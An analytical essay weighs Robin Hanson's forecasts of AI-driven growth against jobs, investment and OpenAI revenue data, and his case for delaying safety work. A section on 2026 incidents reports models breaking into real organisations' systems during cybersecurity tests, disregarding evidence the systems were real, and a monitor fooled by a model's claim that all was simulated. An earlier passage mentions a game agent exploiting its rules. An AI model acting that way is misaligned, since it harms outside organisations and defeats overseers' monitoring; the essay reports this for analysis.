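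Understanding the cells may be harder than that answer suggests. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. It puts the cost of tracing one neuron at about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, many of them much larger than those of zebrafish larvae, so even at $100 each the tracing would cost $8.6 trillion. A wiring diagram also leaves out most of what determines how a cell behaves. No one has recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal's brain, and the problem of working out function from structure alone remains unsolved. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

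### Why copied workers speed up growth

Factories can make machines quickly, but twice as many machines with the same number of workers are not twice as useful. Hanson argues that this limits growth today. If factories could also make workers, machines and workers could grow in number together.

He had put numbers on the idea in a 2001 paper. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard formula for output:

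*Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ*

*L* is labour, *M* is computers, *K* is all other capital, including education, and *A* is the general level of technology. The exponents give the effect of each input. With α = 0.25, for example, 1% more labour produces about 0.25% more output. While only people can do the work of people, steady growth is

*g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)*

where *a* is the growth of general technology, *h* is the growth of the human population and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Once machines can replace workers, labour becomes one more thing that computers supply, and α moves over to join γ:

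*g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)*

Hanson chose what he considered cautious values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% a year and computer prices halving every two years. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year, about his estimate for the world economy. The second gives 45% a year, which doubles output every 18 months.

The numerator grows fivefold because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator falls by half because the economy can reinvest its output in more workers as well as more machines. If customers still insist on human service for some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, even lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit.

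In this model, wages fall about as fast as computer prices unless people pay extra for human service. Humans as a group can still get rich if they own the capital. Hanson warned in the talk that people who own little besides their ability to work could starve without insurance or a sharing arrangement.

Hanson's figure for ems is much shorter than 18 months, and he bases it on past economic growth. In his account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The doubling time therefore fell by a factor of 250 and then about 67. Another fall in that range would bring it to between three weeks and three months, and he settles on about a month. He expects such a change within the next century or so, and thinks the em economy might last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

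An economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 4.7% a year, while one that doubles every month grows by a factor of 4,096 in a year. Hanson therefore thinks technology can transform the world at extraordinary speed. The 2001 model applies to any machine that can replace a human worker and keeps getting cheaper, whether or not it is based on a brain scan. He expects progress toward such machines to be slow, at least through ordinary software, and growth after they arrive to be explosive.

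Forecasts based on past cases depend on which cases the forecaster chooses, and Hanson's outside view gave two different answers. Twenty-year records of AI research suggested that centuries of work remained, while the long history of economic growth suggested a sudden change much sooner. His 2001 paper cites an earlier projection from the growth record, which gave a median date of about 2025 for a switch to an economy that doubles every year or two. He said the uncertainty was large, and that date has now passed without any such switch.

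Economists have a more general reason for caution. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) discuss Joseph Zeira's model of automation, in which growth and capital's share of income both rise as machines take over more tasks. Yet both stayed fairly stable in America for most of the twentieth century, even as automation continued. Hanson can partly explain this, because in his model computers mostly help human workers until they can do most jobs, and growth jumps only then. The past is therefore compatible with his forecast but doesn't lend it much support. Trammell and Korinek survey the standard models in *Economic growth under transformative AI* and find that they allow anything from falling growth to a permanent rise.

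### Too early to be useful

Hanson thought that centuries of slow progress would leave plenty of time to make AI safe, and that most of that work should wait. He did not object to some people worrying about what could go wrong. But he argued that someone in the year 1000 who foresaw the industrial era could have done little to prevent car accidents without a rough idea of how big and fast cars would be and how sharply the roads would bend.

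Hanson compared a misaligned AI, one whose effects drift away from what its owners intended, to other losses of control, such as a car accident or a coup. Anyone guarding against a coup needs to know what form of government they have and whether plotters would seize the roads or the television stations. Hanson thought people knew too little about the eventual AI systems to do much to prevent a loss of control over them.

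Docker pointed out that small examples already existed. For example, an AI agent that is supposed to run a long way in a game may run in circles because that satisfies the rules. Hanson compared this to computer security, which he considered an unusually close analogy. Banks, armies and makers of medical instruments spend heavily on security, while video game companies spend less because they have less to lose. A failure in a game therefore shows little about banks. Hanson said he had no lock on his backpack and an ordinary lock on his front door, but would want a better one if people were breaking into nearby houses and killing the occupants.

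That evidence might come too late. Hanson conceded that if nobody had invented locks, he would want someone working on the idea. But he doubted that people could invent the right protection for machines they had never seen. He asked how anyone could have known, before cars existed, to choose brakes over big bubbles sticking out of the front. Early industrial engineers could have listed general devices such as off switches, regulators and shields, but he wasn't sure they could have done much more.

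He also thought people plan too much. Projects that cost over a billion dollars usually finish late and over budget. He recalled the physicist Freeman Dyson's complaint that heavily planned attempts at innovation did worse than trial and error, and mentioned the effort to design a huge fusion reactor from scratch, which took decades and didn't work. This is good evidence against designing a complete safety system for an imaginary machine, but it is no reason to delay safety research, because trial and error can begin as soon as there is something to test. By late 2022 researchers had language models to experiment with, so their position was very different from that of someone in the year 1000.

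Docker's best objection was that the world spent so little on AI safety that the work could be treated as a cheap hedge. Hanson replied that the money could go into a fund that would grow until the time was right, even if people were by then unwilling to give more. At 5% interest, such a fund would grow about 130-fold in a century but by only 28% in five years. The proposal is therefore very attractive if AI takes as long as Hanson expects, but nearly worthless if it arrives soon, because researchers would run out of time before they could spend the money.

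Hanson worried more about attention and fear than about the money. He thought too much talk of danger could bring regulation, put people off useful work and crowd out other concerns about the future. Docker suggested that people who work on large future problems might be putting too much of their effort into AI safety, and Hanson called that plausible. In 2019 he had also told AI Impacts that early alarms might teach the public to ignore later ones.

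In that conversation he granted that a foom would be an exception. If a powerful AI could appear suddenly, in one place and beyond anyone's influence, all the useful work would have to be done beforehand. If it arrived in a single jump, equally likely in any year and on average two centuries away, the chance would be one in 200 each year, or nearly 10% over twenty years, and Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to act on. With smooth progress, an arrival two centuries away means almost no risk in the next twenty years. His advice to wait loses most of its force if either the long projection or the assumption of smooth progress is wrong.

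### The incidents of 2026

Hanson had said he would want to see misaligned AI in applications where a lot could go wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

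Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the practical effects minimal, but the cases prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

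These cases meet Hanson's demand for something concrete. Anthropic's researchers could use the trial and error he recommended by rerunning a model from a chosen point, changing the evidence it saw and checking whether it stopped. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

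It is less clear how high the stakes were. Nobody had put the models in charge of a bank or a police force. In September's cases they were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards used on released models, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to escape oversight. But the systems they entered belonged to real organisations, which makes the cases closer, in Hanson's comparison, to a burglary down the street than to an unlocked backpack.

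The incidents also fit Hanson's expectation that problems will appear in a limited form before they become disasters, but this helps only if someone notices them. One of the four break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. The company's testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor it tried afterwards would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

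## Economic data: jobs, prices and revenue as tests of an AI revolution

Late in the interview, Docker asked what would show that AI progress had left its old trend. Hanson had already said that indirect measures can give an early warning, while direct ones come later and are clearer. He now described a set of nested circles, from largest to smallest: the whole economy, technology (perhaps a quarter of the economy), computers, AI, machine learning and deep learning, which was tiny. He argued that excitement in the smallest circle proves little, and that a revolution in the economy should be visible in the larger ones. He looked at jobs, what investors pay and what customers pay.

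### Twenty years of American jobs

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 reports from the US Labor Department's occupation database on how automated 832 types of American job (Hanson recalled about 900 in the interview) were between 1999 and 2019. According to Singulariki's *Degree of Automation*, a page built on that database, the question is "How automated is the job?" and the answers become a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 2.08.

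Hanson reasoned that a new kind of automation should change which jobs get automated, and probably how fast, but the data showed neither change. Twenty-five ordinary job features explained over half of the variation in automation scores, and the best predictor was whether equipment set the pace of the work. Those features predicted automation just as they had twenty years earlier, and the average score did not rise significantly. On average, pay and employment neither rose nor fell in jobs that became more automated.

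Scholl and Hanson also tested two published measures of which jobs would be automated next. Both matched past automation, but they added little to a model that already included the 25 features. The forecasters meant to describe a new wave of automation, but they seem to have picked out jobs that already suited older machines.

The result about the rate of automation is weaker than Hanson made it sound in the interview. People probably score a job against what they are used to. An accounts clerk with a spreadsheet might have seemed highly automated in 1999 and ordinary in 2019. Hanson concedes in *Automation* (2019) that if standards drifted in this way, automation "may have increased greatly". Jobs changed in ways that should have raised the average score by about a third of a standard deviation, yet the score did not rise significantly, which may reflect such a drift.

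The data are also sparse, averaging fewer than two reports per job over twenty years. At least 159 of the 832 jobs had only one report, so their data could not show any change.

Averages can also hide large effects. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that automation moves pay and employment in opposite directions. If a machine takes over the hard parts of a job, pay falls and more people can do the work. If it takes over the easy parts, the remaining work demands more skill, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. Across hundreds of jobs, these effects could cancel out. The effect also depends on how much of a job is automated. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which replaced operators, with a tool that files an economist's expenses, leaving more time for economics.

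The biggest limitation is that the data end a year before GPT-3. In a May 2025 note added to his post *No Recent Automation Revolution* (Hanson, 2020), Hanson relayed Scholl's report that five more years of data had not changed the results much. Those years include roughly the first two of ChatGPT, when many employers were only starting to use it. The original paper also suggested that workers had little to fear even if an automation revolution did come, but data from twenty years without one can't support that claim.

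### Young workers since ChatGPT

Payroll records are more recent and much more detailed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed workers of that age, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers held steady. Most of the decline was in occupations where AI tends to replace people's work rather than help with it.

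The three economists extended the data to June 2026 in a revision that August. On a simpler measure, which does not adjust for how each firm was doing, the gap had widened from about 15% in July 2025 to 19%, according to a summary by Leng Mou (冷眸, 2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu. Companies mostly hired fewer beginners, so the figure does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs.

The economists are cautious about the cause in their revision. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it opened before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys.

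One such survey shows no clear effect on new graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the first summer when they thought AI might be common enough at work to matter. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

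Both findings could be right. Most graduates don't go into the most exposed occupations, and someone who can't find work as a programmer may take another job instead of staying unemployed.

The Stanford team found no widespread job losses across the economy. Among workers of all ages combined, employment in more and less exposed occupations has kept rising roughly together. Hanson's doubts about mass job losses therefore still look sound. But the exposed occupations include software engineering and customer service, which have little in common with work done at a machine's pace. If AI caused the young workers' losses, automation has begun to affect a different kind of job, which is one of the signs Hanson said to look for.

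Employment figures may also lag well behind what AI can do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says he believes ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of about 35 when he ran it under President Obama. He also thinks AI directed by senior economists could do 95% of the work he did there as a junior in the 1990s.

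Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, have similar training but spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, so Furman considers them safer. Measures that rate a whole occupation's exposure to AI would probably miss that difference. His estimate is a personal judgement, and many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed with him about the Council. Even if he is right, jobs would disappear only once someone decided to run the office that way.

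### What investors pay

Share prices can move long before employment does. Hanson said that if investors saw a revolution coming, they would bid up the price of whatever it needed, including the most suitable computers, the companies likely to own the software and the workers who knew the techniques. Docker replied that much of this was already happening, since Google was very valuable and machine-learning researchers were very well paid.

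Hanson answered that even a small chance of a revolution can move a price a lot. If a company has a 5% chance of becoming twenty times as valuable and otherwise keeps its current value, its expected value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times today's. Its shares could therefore almost double while investors still thought the revolution very unlikely.

He therefore compared the 2010s with earlier booms. Technology shares rose much more sharply against the rest of the market in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s than in the 2010s. He thought AI had barely affected the value of the computer industry and found it implausible that AI was the main driver of Google's or Apple's share price.

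That description was soon out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on capital investments. Gwern's *‘AI economics’ directory* lists headlines from that year about $250 million pay for AI researchers and a possible $500 billion valuation for OpenAI.

It is less clear whether investors expect more now than they did in the dot-com years. The economist Eric Swanson, in UC Irvine's *What would the stock market and economy look like without AI?* (2026), remembers more of a frenzy in the earlier boom, when many companies had no profits. Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, and finds that the American stock market has been in one for a long time. Neither uses Hanson's measure, how far technology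 shares had moved relative to other sectors.

High share prices may only mean that investors are overexcited. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* notes that many of the most popular dot-com shares collapsed even though the internet did better than many optimists had forecast. An essay from the economics institute INET calls the AI boom a bubble and points to circular deals among chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers. If a chip maker invests in a company that then buys its chips, the chip maker is funding some of the demand for its own chips.

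A revolution could also come without high share prices. A share's value depends on the profit the company can keep, which may be small compared with the benefit to everyone else. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition drives the price towards cost and customers get most of the gain.

Investors may also fail to see a change coming. Docker raised this possibility, but Hanson moved on to his next measure without answering. The prices Hanson found unremarkable were from 2022, just before ChatGPT and the spending that followed. Although they accurately reflected what investors expected, they were a poor guide to the next three years.

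### The bet with Alex Tabarrok

Hanson thought the most direct measure was whether customers would pay. People were excited about GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, so he asked whether these systems were finding a market. He had bet his George Mason colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than $1 billion.

In the interview Hanson guessed that the bet ran for ten years. *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a much earlier deadline, the end of 2024. The bet was fair when he made it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), noted that forecasters were split and agreed that $1 billion was a reasonable threshold for 50-50 odds. Hanson still quoted those odds in the interview.

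OpenAI's sales then grew very quickly. Most of the published figures are annualised, meaning what the company would earn in a year at its current rate. The first three below come from *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?*, a prediction market question. The last two come from Fortune, including its June 2025 report on the $10 billion mark (Fortune, 2025).

| Date | OpenAI's revenue per year |
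|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1 billion |
| February 2024 | $2 billion |
| June 2024 | $3.4 billion |
| June 2025 | $10 billion |
| November 2025 | about $13 billion |

Even if sales had not grown between the first three dates, OpenAI would have earned about $500 million from August 2023 to January 2024 and another $500 million by the end of April. Nearly all of that came from GPT models, so they had passed the threshold at least eight months before the deadline. On the same assumption, 2024 revenue was at least $2.7 billion.

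Hanson lost the bet whichever deadline applied, because a later one only gives the revenue more time to grow. When Metaculus closed the question, forecasters gave him a 0.1% chance of winning. The site had not resolved the question as of January 2025, and Hanson does not appear to have conceded publicly.

Hanson had said beforehand that $1 billion is tiny in the world economy, and that people who were unsure whether AI would earn that much could hardly be expecting a revolution. The $13 billion is also small, about one six-thousandth of the $80 trillion at which Alexander put the world economy in 2021, so Hanson's defeat is only limited evidence of a revolution. But Hanson had chosen this measure as the most direct sign that a big change was about to start, and he was wrong about it by a wide margin. Revenue grew tenfold in the 22 months to June 2025, doubling about every six and a half months.

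Revenue is not profit, however, and investors have been subsidizing customers. OpenAI's losses grew from $540 million in 2022 to $1.5 billion in 2023 and $5 billion in 2024, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in the last five months of 2025, OpenAI took in $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on the computing power to answer users' requests. That left $2 billion for all other costs, including staff, marketing and research.

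Sales can also understate the value of a product that most people use for free. In spring 2025 OpenAI had 500 million weekly users but only 3 million paying business users.

### Growth and the division of income

Hanson's largest circle is the whole economy, where an AI revolution should eventually bring faster growth. Growth figures can be misleading, however, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later does useful work with it.

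Productivity is a better test of whether AI is helping people produce more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures it as output per hour worked.

Growth and productivity need not change much at first, even if AI eventually has a very large effect. Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American income per person has grown steadily by about 2% a year for 150 years. In his model, tasks depend on each other like links in a chain, so the tasks people still do limit total output. If AI did half of the work on a product instantly and for free, the other half would take as long as before, so output could at most double.

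Jones expects these weak links to delay AI's effects, perhaps for decades, but he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all of them. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. He finished the paper before the company approached him.) His reasoning is close to Hanson's argument about general-purpose technologies, and both are hard to test against current growth, because slow growth now is compatible with either a small eventual effect or a very large one.

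Hanson's milestone for the whole economy is the point when computers and software earn as much as human workers. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of American income. A fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would not by itself meet that milestone.

Even if the labour share dropped below half, the milestone could be far off, because the rest of income does not all go to computers and software. It includes rent on flats, oil companies' profits, interest, some taxes, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines, and even the earnings of self-employed people, which are partly payment for their own work. AI could lower the labour share, for instance by raising chip makers' profits, but higher rents or oil profits would lower it too.

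If employees received 48% of income, for example, computers and software could match them only if everything else took no more than 4%. Computers and software actually receive a far smaller share than employees. In his 2001 growth model, Hanson gave computers a weight of 0.02, which in a competitive market means about 2% of income. Even if that share has since grown fivefold, it is only about a fifth of employees' share.
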